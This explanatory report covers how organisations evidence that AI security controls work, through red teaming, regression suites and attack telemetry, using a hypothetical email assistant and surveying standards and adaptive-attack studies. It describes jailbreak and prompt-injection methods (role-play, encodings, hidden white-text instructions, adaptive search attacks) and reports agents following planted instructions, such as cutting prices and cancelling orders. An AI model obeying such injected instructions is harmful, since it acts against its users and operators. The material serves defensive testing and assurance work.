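# Adversarial testing and attack telemetry as evidence that AI security controls work

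## What it means to show that a security control is working

Security controls, such as input filters, permission rules and alerts to engineers, are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks on an AI system. An organisation that wants customers, auditors or regulators to rely on its controls has to show that they work in practice, mainly through adversarial testing and attack telemetry. Adversarial testing takes two forms. In a red-team campaign, people or programs make an organised attempt to defeat the controls, with a stated goal, access and budget. A regression suite is a stored set of past attacks and their variants, which engineers rerun after changes to see whether old failures have returned. Attack telemetry is the record of real attacks on the live system, made up of logs, alerts and reviewed cases.

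The word "control" comes from ordinary information security. The most common definition under *security control* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the safeguards or countermeasures that an organisation prescribes to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A safeguard meets this definition if someone prescribed it for that purpose, even if it doesn't work, so its effectiveness has to be shown separately.

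A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) with access to a mailbox. It summarises incoming messages, drafts replies and can send them. The company has added three controls. A filter screens incoming mail for instructions aimed at the assistant. A permission rule makes the assistant ask the user before it sends anything outside the company, and an alert goes to the security team whenever that rule blocks a message.

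### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

The clearest account of how to prove that a control works comes from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of American listed companies. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring a manager's signature on large payments. Although the standard wasn't written for AI, paragraphs .42 to .54 are useful here because they separate two questions that people easily confuse.

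Design effectiveness means that a control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that the control operates as designed and that the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. For the email assistant's permission rule, the design question is whether asking the user would stop an attacker from stealing mail. If users click "yes" to every request out of habit, the design is poor even though the software asks every time. The operating question is whether the assistant asked for every outside message over the past six months, including those staff sent from their phones. Records and test results that help show whether it did are operating evidence.

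Security auditors use the same distinction. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a service provider, such as a cloud company. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor in a "type 2" report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and whether they operated effectively throughout a specified period. The auditor must also describe the tests and their results, so readers can see the basis for the opinion.

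The US government's counterpart is the fifth revision of Special Publication 800-53A (NIST, 2022), a set of procedures for assessing security and privacy controls. Assessors have to find out whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" (NIST, *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, 2016). When it announced the draft of that revision, NIST (2021) warned against treating assessments as checklists, simple pass/fail results or paperwork for passing an audit.

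NIST's mention of the desired outcome is important for AI systems because a control can operate as intended and still let an attack through. Suppose an email with a planted instruction gets past the invented company's filter. The filter may never have run because an engineer had switched it off for calendar invitations, which is a failure of operation. Or it may have run as designed and classified the message as harmless, in which case the design was too weak for the attack. The company needs to know which happened before it can repair anything, and it cannot learn this from a record that only shows the attack succeeded. To count as evidence of operating effectiveness, test results therefore need to include the control's own logs alongside the outcome of each attack.

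### The auditor's rules of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, ranks highest.

| Test, weakest first | Signature on large payments | Permission rule on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the clerk whether a manager signs | Ask the engineer whether the rule is on |
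| Observation | Watch a payment go through | Watch the assistant handle a morning's mail |
| Inspection of documents | Read the signed forms | Read the settings and the log of requests to users |
| Re-performance | Repeat the manager's check on past payments | Get the assistant to attempt an outside message and see whether it asks |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. NIST SP 800-53A gives assessors a comparable set of methods, called examine, interview and test, and they can apply each at different levels of depth and coverage, starting from a basic representative sample. In an automated assessment, "test" means comparing the state or behaviour the organisation wants with what it actually has.

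Adversarial testing sits at the re-performance end of this scale, since the tester makes the control act and records what happens. It also goes further than a financial audit normally does, because the tester writes inputs to make the control fail rather than repeating a check on ordinary business transactions.

Testing a control more extensively or over a longer period provides more evidence, and tests close to the date of management's own assessment carry more weight than tests early in the year. An auditor with a limited budget cannot do all of this, and the PCAOB asks for a balance between recent tests and tests over a sufficient period. If a red team attacks the email assistant for one week in March, the results are weak evidence about whether its controls work in September, and weaker still if the company has replaced the model in between.

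How much evidence is enough depends on two risks, according to the PCAOB: the risk that the control might not be effective, and the risk that a serious weakness would result if it were not. On that reasoning, the invented company should spend more of its testing on the rule for outgoing mail than on a filter that keeps the assistant's drafts polite.

The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. But it also accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, because internal control gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance. Whether one failure shows that a control isn't working depends on what the organisation claimed for it. If the invented company claims that no message ever leaves without the user's confirmation, a single message that does so refutes the claim. If the company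 claims only that its filter catches most planted instructions, one miss doesn't refute the claim, and judging it requires knowing how many misses there were in how many tries.

Showing that a control works is especially hard compared with showing that it fails when the evidence comes from adversarial testing. A tester who gets through has shown that the control can be bypassed, but one who fails has shown only that they did not find a way through with the time and access they had. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, NIST (2025) similarly says that current evaluations are useful but may underestimate the weaknesses that someone with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

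### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attack success rate

Two kinds of attack matter most for a system like the email assistant. The first is the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. For example, a model whose developer has forbidden limericks might refuse a direct request for one, but write one when the user asks it to play a retired sailor who speaks only in limericks. NIST lists role-play among the common manual techniques. Others include putting the request into a less common language or an encoding such as Morse code, which the model can still process but its safety training may not have covered.

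In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a prompt, or in material that the system reads, to make the system act against the intent of its operator or user. For example, a colleague might send an email about lunch that includes a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the injection works, the recipient's email assistant ends its summary with that word. This is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to make the assistant forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. NIST calls it *indirect* prompt injection when a third party plants the text in this way, and the victim is often the assistant's own user.

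The weakness behind this is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The user's request and the body of the email reach the model together, and nothing in the format reliably marks the email as text to summarise rather than obey. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands into a field meant for data. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, though, because NIST also has a category of direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the system's main user, and a planted email can itself contain a jailbreak.

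Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated procedure and scoring rule:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this as a standard metric across the research literature. Its definition varies from study to study, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) acknowledges, and the variation can change the number a good deal. Suppose that a red team holds 40 conversations with the email assistant, sends five messages in each, and reaches its goal once in each of six conversations (all invented figures). The rate is 3% if counted by message (6 out of 200) and 15% if counted by conversation (6 out of 40). It also depends on whether a draft addressed to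 an outsider counts as a success or the assistant must send it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of unlike attack success rates or on measurements of low validity. A rate is close to meaningless without its procedure and scoring rule, and comparing rates from different procedures reveals little.

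The attack success rate also doesn't predict how often the system will fail in ordinary use. A 3% success rate among hostile messages does not mean that 3% of all mail will compromise the assistant. Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, explains that standard evaluations use inputs that reflect what the model will encounter in use, while adversarial tests use inputs selected because they are likely to produce a bad output.

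### Where AI controls strain the auditor's model

The rules of evidence in AS 2201 apply to AI controls, but less smoothly than to payments, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. *Input threats*, part of a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, explains that a signed record of the response alone therefore proves little, so the log has to link the input, the model version and settings, and the output.

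In financial auditing, the PCAOB treats an automated control as generally lower risk than one that relies on a person, provided the general IT controls around it are effective. This is presumably because a program that adds up a column correctly today will do so tomorrow. The email assistant's permission rule deserves that confidence if it is ordinary code, but the filter may not if it is a language model, because one correct result would not guarantee the next.

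The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested attacks that hijack AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools, as the email assistant does). The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it repeated the attacks instead of trying each only once, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. A system that resists an attack once may therefore fail when the attack is repeated. In a hypothetical case where a planted email works one time in fifty, the system will most likely pass a single test, but an attacker who sends the email fifty times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

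The deeper difficulty, probably with larger consequences, is that attackers choose their inputs after studying the control. Auditors also have to consider dishonesty. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against error, and it asks auditors to consider whether managers could override them. But an auditor who checks forty payments and finds that all are signed can infer something about the unchecked payments, as long as they resemble the forty. The same inference fails for attacks, because an attacker who learns that the email filter reacts to the phrase "forward this message" will word the request differently. Next month's attacks will therefore differ from the tested ones in exactly the ways that help them get past the filter.

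This is why NIST, in its account of CAISI's experiments, concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, with testers revising their attacks as the defence responds. A red team can find other weaknesses in a new system even when it withstands known attacks. OWASP points out that many attacks depend on experimentation, which is also one reason to limit how many requests each user can make. A limit makes experimentation slower and more laborious, and gives defenders more time to notice it.

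### What each kind of evidence can answer

A red-team campaign tests whether an attacker can get through. It comes nearest to re-performance under hostile conditions. Such campaigns can be very large. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. However, the finding holds only for the time of the test. NIST notes that assessments may change when someone develops a new attack or when the model's capabilities improve.

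Engineers use a regression suite to find out whether an old failure has returned. They can run it after every change, which no organisation could do with a full campaign of human attackers. The suite contains only attacks that somebody has already found, so a clean run shows that those attacks still fail at the time of the run, but it does not test for new ones.

Attack telemetry provides evidence of what attackers are trying against the live system and how much of it the defenders notice. In the auditor's ranking, it resembles inspecting records, which is a weaker test than re-performance, but it covers the real system in use over months. A log that shows no attacks may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitoring missed an attack. According to OWASP, all monitoring depends on the logged data being complete and accurate.

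Red teaming, regression testing and telemetry inform one another. Suppose that in March a red team gets an instruction past the email assistant's filter by hiding it in a calendar invitation. Engineers repair the filter and add the attack to the regression suite. A rerun in June shows that a model update has made the attack work again. In July, telemetry shows instructions inside scanned attachments, which neither the red team nor the suite had covered. The security team then needs to add this attack to its tests and find out how many such attachments arrived before anyone looked.

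## What standards and laws require, and the claim they leave to be written

Whether a successful attack counts against a control depends on what the organisation claimed for that control, so someone has to write the claim. Several security standards and laws now require adversarial testing of AI systems, and some set an interval for it, but none of the provisions compared below specifies what share of attacks may succeed before a control counts as ineffective.

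### Voluntary standards

The AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary catalogue of security controls for organisations that build or use AI, with separate auditing guidelines for each role in the supply chain. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a company that uses AI services needs an independent assessment at least once a year and should not rely solely on its provider's audits. It should also run regular red-team exercises against its input and output checks, use the findings to improve the checks, and track their effectiveness with defined metrics. The company decides how often to run the exercises and what values the metrics should reach. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors of companies that build applications on AI models should look for records of red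 teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

One control in the matrix, on application security testing, comes close to requiring a pass level. It requires an organisation to have a testing strategy that includes criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and versions. But the organisation chooses the criteria, so lax criteria would also satisfy the wording.

HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme best known in American health care, is more exact about timing. An organisation must assess the security of its AI system before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. It must then take whatever measures it deems necessary in response to the results. Assessors score whether the organisation has a policy and a procedure, whether it carried them out, and whether it measures and manages the process.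 They may sample security reports to confirm that the assessments happened on time. On this wording, an organisation could score well even if its report showed that most attacks succeeded, provided it responded appropriately.

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark has the shortest interval, recommending red-team exercises monthly or quarterly (control AI-7). It also recommends that organisations log attack success rates, rank weaknesses by severity, fix them and test again. A separate monitoring control (AI-6) covers alerts for jailbreak attempts and unusual access to data, and includes simulated attacks to check that the monitoring works. Microsoft rates both controls "must have", but doesn't set a maximum acceptable attack success rate. In one of its worked examples, a customer-service chatbot "successfully blocks prompt injection attempts", with no figure for how many it blocked. Microsoft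 also has a commercial interest, since most of the recommended steps name one of its products.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, is the least specific. Its Measure 2.7 calls for organisations to evaluate and document an AI system's security and resilience, but does not specify who should do the testing or how often.

### AIUC-1 and the businesses around it

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces all the standard's requirements. The standard requires adversarial testing at least quarterly, which can include prompt injection, jailbreaking and simulated malicious use of the agent's tools. Outside experts must also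 test tool calls (the actions that an agent takes through other software) at least quarterly. The organisation must have alerts for hostile inputs, record suspected attacks and review its detection rules every quarter.

The requirements contain only one percentage. They give a change that moves performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction as an example of one that needs formal approval. An organisation can use this to decide when to review a new version, but a system that consistently fails half its tests would never reach that threshold.

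AIUC's financial interest in the standard has drawn criticism. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test properly, but how strong it is depends on how much of the insured risk AIUC keeps and how long claims take to arrive.

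The certification process adds to the concern because AIUC tests repairs that it has advised on. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes how AIUC first helps the client find and close gaps, then runs the tests. Sigman works for Schellman, which AIUC has accredited as an auditor, so he has an interest in presenting the scheme favourably. The auditors' role is narrower than the word "certification" may suggest. For example, BSI assesses a client's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

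A buyer also needs to know what a certificate covers. Zeltser notes that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and he advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included. They should also ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A large test count can't replace this information. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories to earn certification. That shows considerable effort, but a buyer can't interpret the figure without knowing how many tests the agents failed and what counted as a failure.

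AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns against relying too heavily on certificates. It distinguishes in its submission between certification, which normally shows conformity with stated criteria, and an assessment of whether the controls on a particular deployment are well designed and operating effectively. A company could therefore hold a certificate and still lack evidence about the system its customers use.

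### Binding law

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the articles most relevant to attacks apply to limited groups. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. At the end of 2026, providers can therefore use Article 15 to prepare, but it is not yet enforceable.

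Among these instruments, Article 9 of the same Act comes closest to requiring a tolerated failure rate. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The provider must therefore commit to a number before testing, but the Act lets the provider choose it.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which many other products build on. Providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect the model itself against theft and tampering. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. Companies that sign it undertake, with some exceptions, to bring in independent external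 evaluators. Here again, each company also undertakes to define its own criteria for how much systemic risk it accepts.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, and California AB 1405 for a registry of AI auditors. These measures address who examines the evidence and when, but someone still has to write the claim that auditors will examine.

The invented company, whose email assistant runs on another firm's model, probably falls outside both Article 15 and Article 55. An office assistant isn't normally a high-risk use, and the duties for general-purpose models fall on the firm that supplies the model. Pressure to test the assistant will more likely come from customers and insurers, who may ask the company to meet one of the voluntary standards.

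| Instrument | Force | Who tests | How often | Monitoring | Records | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Voluntary | The organisation, with independent assessors for the audit | Red teaming "regularly", audit at least yearly | Metrics for input and output checks | Red-team reports, audit findings, repairs | Organisation sets its own acceptance criteria |
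| AIUC, AIUC-1 | Voluntary | AIUC runs the tests, accredited auditors assess controls | At least every three months | Alerts for hostile inputs, quarterly review of detection | Test cases and outcomes, system logs | None in the published requirements |
| HITRUST | Voluntary | Not specified | Before new models or major infrastructure changes, then at least yearly | Not part of this requirement | Security reports, responses to findings | None, assessors score the maturity of the process |
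| Microsoft, AI-6 and AI-7 | Voluntary | The organisation's developers, security staff and subject experts | Monthly or quarterly | Real-time alerts, simulated attacks to check them | Attack success rates, methods, findings, repairs | None |
| NIST, Measure 2.7 | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Not part of this measure | Documented evaluation | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider | Before sale, with consistent performance afterwards | Measures to detect and respond to attacks | Technical documentation and logs, under other articles | "Appropriate" level, with thresholds that the provider sets under Article 9 |
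| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Article binding since August 2025, code voluntary | The provider, usually with outside evaluators under the code | No interval in the article | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | Documented adversarial tests, incident records | Signatories of the code set their own criteria |

### Why the number is missing

The comparison supports the view that these instruments prescribe an activity without stating a tolerable failure rate. They differ on frequency. AIUC-1, HITRUST and Microsoft set an interval for testing, the AI Controls Matrix sets one for the audit, and NIST's measure and the two EU articles set none.

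There are good reasons not to put a universal number in a standard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different procedures often aren't comparable. If a standard allowed 5% of attacks to succeed, a company could meet it by hiring less skilled attackers. The harm from a successful attack also varies widely between systems, so the same 5% might be acceptable for an assistant that can only summarise mail and far too high for one that can pay invoices. AIUC likewise recommends against universal numerical thresholds for judging how much an AI system matters to a bank, and says the bank must decide whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite.

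The organisation with the most to gain from a pass also chooses the pass mark, so it could run the tests, find that 8% of attacks succeed and then claim that its limit had always been 10%. The simplest protection is to write down the limit, with the reasons for it, before the tests begin. As a second safeguard, AIUC says in its submission that people outside the development team should challenge the test plan and the thresholds. Whoever later judges the evidence will have to decide how independent those people need to be in practice.

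### The parts of a testable claim

The invented company's email assistant can also send files. The threat is an outsider who hides instructions in an incoming email that make the assistant send a company file to an outside address. Before writing its claims, the company specifies its filter, permission rule and alert more exactly:

1. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts messages into harmless and suspicious, and it holds back anything suspicious.
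2. The permission rule runs in ordinary code outside the model and blocks every message from the assistant to a recipient who is not on an approved list. The earlier version of the rule asked the user for confirmation, and the company replaced it because staff clicked "yes" out of habit.
3. Each time the rule blocks a message, the system raises an alert, which someone on the security team has to review within a day.

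The company's first draft of its claim is "Our assistant is protected against prompt injection." No test result could refute this. If a tester gets a file out, the company can reply that the attack was unrealistic, that the tester used an old version or that it never promised perfect protection. A testable claim specifies in advance which attacks count, which version it covers and how much protection it promises.

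| Part of the claim | Entry for the email assistant (all invented) |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with fixed versions of the model, its standing instructions, the classifier and the permission rule |
| Boundary | The assistant, every tool it can use, the three controls and the security team's alert queue |
| Asset | Files in staff mailboxes and on the shared drive |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant send any of these files to a recipient who is not on the approved list |
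| Access | Can email any member of staff, has no company account, knows how the three controls work |
| Budget | Two skilled testers for ten working days, with up to 1,000 emails |
| Success criterion | A separate one for each control |
| Tolerated rate | A separate one for each control |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |

The version and boundary matter because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. AIUC lists what may belong inside an agent's boundary, including its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, human approval points and connected systems, and concludes that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a deployment is properly controlled. A company can also make its results look better by drawing the boundary too narrowly. If the email assistant can attach files to calendar invitations but the claim covers only email, an attacker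 could use invitations to send files out, and the tests wouldn't cover that route.

Naming the asset and the goal keeps trivial successes from counting as serious ones. If a planted instruction makes the assistant end a summary with "pineapple", that shows the model follows outsiders' instructions, which is worth knowing, but no file has left the company. Naming the goal also makes clear what the claim leaves out, in this case an attacker who wants the assistant to delete mail or mislead its user.

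The claim states the attacker's access and budget because a failed attack is evidence only about attackers with similar means. The company should assume a well-informed attacker, since a former employee could know how the controls work. It should also record which attacks the claim doesn't cover. For example, an attacker with a stolen staff password could simply download the files, so the company needs other controls to prevent that.

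The testers need a success criterion that they can observe independently of the model, such as a record in the mail server's log of a message with the file attached. The assistant's statement that it sent the file, or refused to, is weaker evidence because it may be wrong. Similarly, AIUC notes that the reasoning some models display may not match the steps that produced the action. It recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and resulting actions.

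The tolerated rate needs a unit, and for the classifier the company counts each distinct email once. Otherwise a tester who finds one email that works could raise the rate by sending it another hundred times, or lower it by padding the test with crude attempts. The company also has to allow for persistent attackers. At a 5% miss rate, someone who sends 50 different hostile emails has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through, if the tries are independent. That rate is tolerable only if another control can prevent harm from the emails that get through. The tolerated rate also determines how many attempts testers must make before their results can support a claim that the classifier meets it.

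The company must show operating effectiveness for the whole six-month period, including after any change to the system. AIUC lists events that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model, revised instructions, additional tools, different permissions and a material incident. It prefers a targeted reassessment where the organisation can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the invented company changes only the model in April, it has to repeat any test of how the model behaves. The test of the permission rule may remain valid, as long as the new model has no new way to send files.

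### When the model declines and when the system blocks

Two things can keep the assistant from sending a payroll file to a stranger. The model may decline to follow the hidden instruction, or it may follow the instruction and try to send the file, but the permission rule blocks the message. A test record that contains only "no file left the company" doesn't show which happened, although the two cases support very different expectations about the next attack.

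Microsoft treats standing instructions and access restrictions as separate controls. Its AI-3 covers standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, for example to ignore any user input that contradicts them. Its AI-4 restricts each of an agent's functions to the minimum access its purpose requires. Standing instructions reach the model through the same channel as the attack, so their effect depends on which text the model follows, whereas a restriction in ordinary code applies either way.

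Auditing guidance can blur this difference. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe a model's internal safety mechanisms, such as refusal behaviour and output filtering, as the "first line of security boundary enforcement". Refusal usefully reduces the number of dangerous attempts. But a model's tendency to refuse varies with the wording of the attack and sometimes from one try to the next, so calling refusal a boundary overstates its reliability.

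A hypothetical example shows why each defense needs its own test. Testers send 200 hostile emails to the complete system, and the classifier stops 192 of them. The model tries to send a file in response to 3 of the remaining 8, and the permission rule blocks all 3. The company could truthfully report that none of the 200 attacks succeeded, but the campaign provides very little evidence about the model, which faced only 8 emails, or the rule, which faced only 3 attempts.

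To measure how the model behaves, the testers should switch off the classifier in a test copy and give the model each of the 200 emails several times, revising the emails as they learn what works. The resulting rate holds for that version of the model under that procedure. When the developer retrains a model to repair a weakness, the testers have to start again. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers call for such retesting, under adversarial conditions where applicable.

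Engineers can test the permission rule without the model by calling the assistant's send function directly with recipients who aren't on the approved list. Repeating one address a thousand times would add little, since a flaw in ordinary code usually produces the same error every time. Varied tests would reveal more, so the engineers should try blind copies, addresses that differ from an approved one by a single letter, group addresses that include an outsider, and every other tool that could send a file out. They should also check whether the assistant can add names to the approved list, because a model that can edit the list can get around the rule.

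AIUC describes a comparable case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The transaction limits, the log of tool calls and the settings that restrict the payment tool are evidence that the company put the restriction in place. A separate test, in which an assessor attempts unauthorised actions, provides evidence that the restriction works. The invented company needs both kinds of evidence for its permission rule, because the settings may be correct and one of the assistant's tools may still bypass them.

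Even a perfect rule blocks only recipients who are not on the list, so an attacker who controls an approved supplier's mailbox can still receive a file. Staff who can't send a document to a new client will also ask for exceptions, and the list protects less as it grows. The company should therefore test how people get onto the list as well as whether the rule enforces it.

### Three controls and their claims

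With the shared terms fixed, the company can write a separate claim for each control. All figures are invented.

| Control | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Our filter stops malicious emails." | The classifier lets through at most 5% of distinct emails in which testers with the stated access and budget have hidden an instruction to send a file outside. It holds back at most 0.1% of legitimate mail. |
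| Permission rule | "The assistant can't leak data." | No message from the assistant reaches a recipient who was not on the approved list when it was sent, whatever instruction the model has followed. The tolerated number is zero. |
| Alert | "We monitor the assistant around the clock." | Every block by the permission rule raises an alert within five minutes. Someone on the security team records a decision on at least 95% of alerts within 24 hours, weekends included, and on all of them within 72 hours. |

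The second sentence of the classifier's claim limits false alarms, because a classifier that held back all mail would never miss an attack. If staff receive 20,000 legitimate emails a day, a limit of 0.1% means that up to 20 of them wait for someone to release them. A limit of 1% would allow 200, and the company would probably switch the classifier off within a week. The testers therefore have to run ordinary mail through the classifier as well as attacks, and report both rates for the same settings. Otherwise the company could quote the miss rate from a strict setting and the false-alarm rate from a lenient one.

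A tolerated number of zero is reasonable for the permission rule, which is ordinary code with a narrow task. The company can also check this claim over the whole period, which it can't do for the claim about the classifier. The mail server records every message that the assistant sends, so engineers can compare each recipient with the approved list as it stood at that moment. This requires a dated history of the list, which they need to start keeping before January because nobody can reliably reconstruct it in July.

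For the alert, the claim concerns people as much as software, and testing it takes two checks. Engineers count the blocks in the rule's own log and compare them with the alerts in the queue to find any that are missing. Then they compare the time of each alert with the time of the recorded decision to see whether the reviewer met the deadline. Neither check shows that the decisions were right. A reviewer who closes forty alerts in a minute still meets the deadline, so the company also needs to insert harmless test attacks and see whether reviewers recognise them.

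The alert also depends on the permission rule, because it goes off only when the rule blocks something. If an attacker has the file sent to the hijacked mailbox of an approved supplier, the rule allows the message and no alert goes off. Only the classifier and the model's own behaviour can then stop the attack, and the company has already accepted that the classifier may miss one hostile email in twenty. The company should state beside the three claims that they exclude this case, and then decide whether the assistant needs to send payroll files to suppliers.

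## Running a red-team campaign whose results count as evidence

The company now has three claims that a red team could refute. A failure to refute them counts in the company's favour only if the testers had a fair chance of succeeding. The company therefore has to settle most of the campaign's design before anyone sends the first hostile email.

### Goal, access and budget

The claim for the email assistant already fixes the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. The company still has to decide whether the testers may see what happens to each email they send.

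A red-team campaign may find successful attacks only if the attacker can see how its earlier attempts went. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In an experiment on three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. An attacker without that history had the same number of attempts but succeeded in none of its 36 contests.

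Attackers can rehearse elsewhere, even if they never learn why an email to the real assistant failed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers gave it a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, along with a simulation to practise on. The model then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. The company should assume that a serious attacker could build a similar practice copy of the email assistant, so its testers should see the classifier's verdict on each email and everything the assistant does in response.

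Testers should try to extract dull files as well as sensitive ones. A model may refuse to send a payroll file because payroll looks sensitive, without recognising that the instruction came from an outsider. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the attacker a harmless goal unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record someone's vital signs. A model that does so has followed an outsider's instruction, regardless of how well it recognises dangerous actions.

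The test copy has to handle memory the same way as the live assistant. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, the attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. If the email assistant starts afresh with each message, testing it in one long conversation could make it look safer than it is.

Finally, the testers should use the whole budget. If they stop at the first success, the company learns about only one weakness. If they give up after three days without a success, the company can't claim that its controls withstood ten days of attack.

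### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A static test set takes the least work. It is a fixed list of attacks that nobody revises in response to the defence. Engineers can run one in an hour, and because the inputs stay the same, they can compare two versions of the assistant directly. But the developers of a defence may have designed it with those attacks in mind.

The best-known study of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It was published in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. The team tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12.

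The 12 defences work in four ways. Some add wording to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks. A third group screens text with a separate detector, much like the email assistant's classifier. The rest rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes an input, scores the system's response, selects the most promising candidates and revises them. The team ran this loop in four ways:

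- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help, so they need access to those values.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attempts.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the best attempts over many generations.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

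Two of the prompt-based defences show how large the gap can be. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini it succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against prompt sandwiching.

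A selection of the team's AgentDojo results shows why a low static score is hard to interpret:

| Model | Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | None | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 68% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
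| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |

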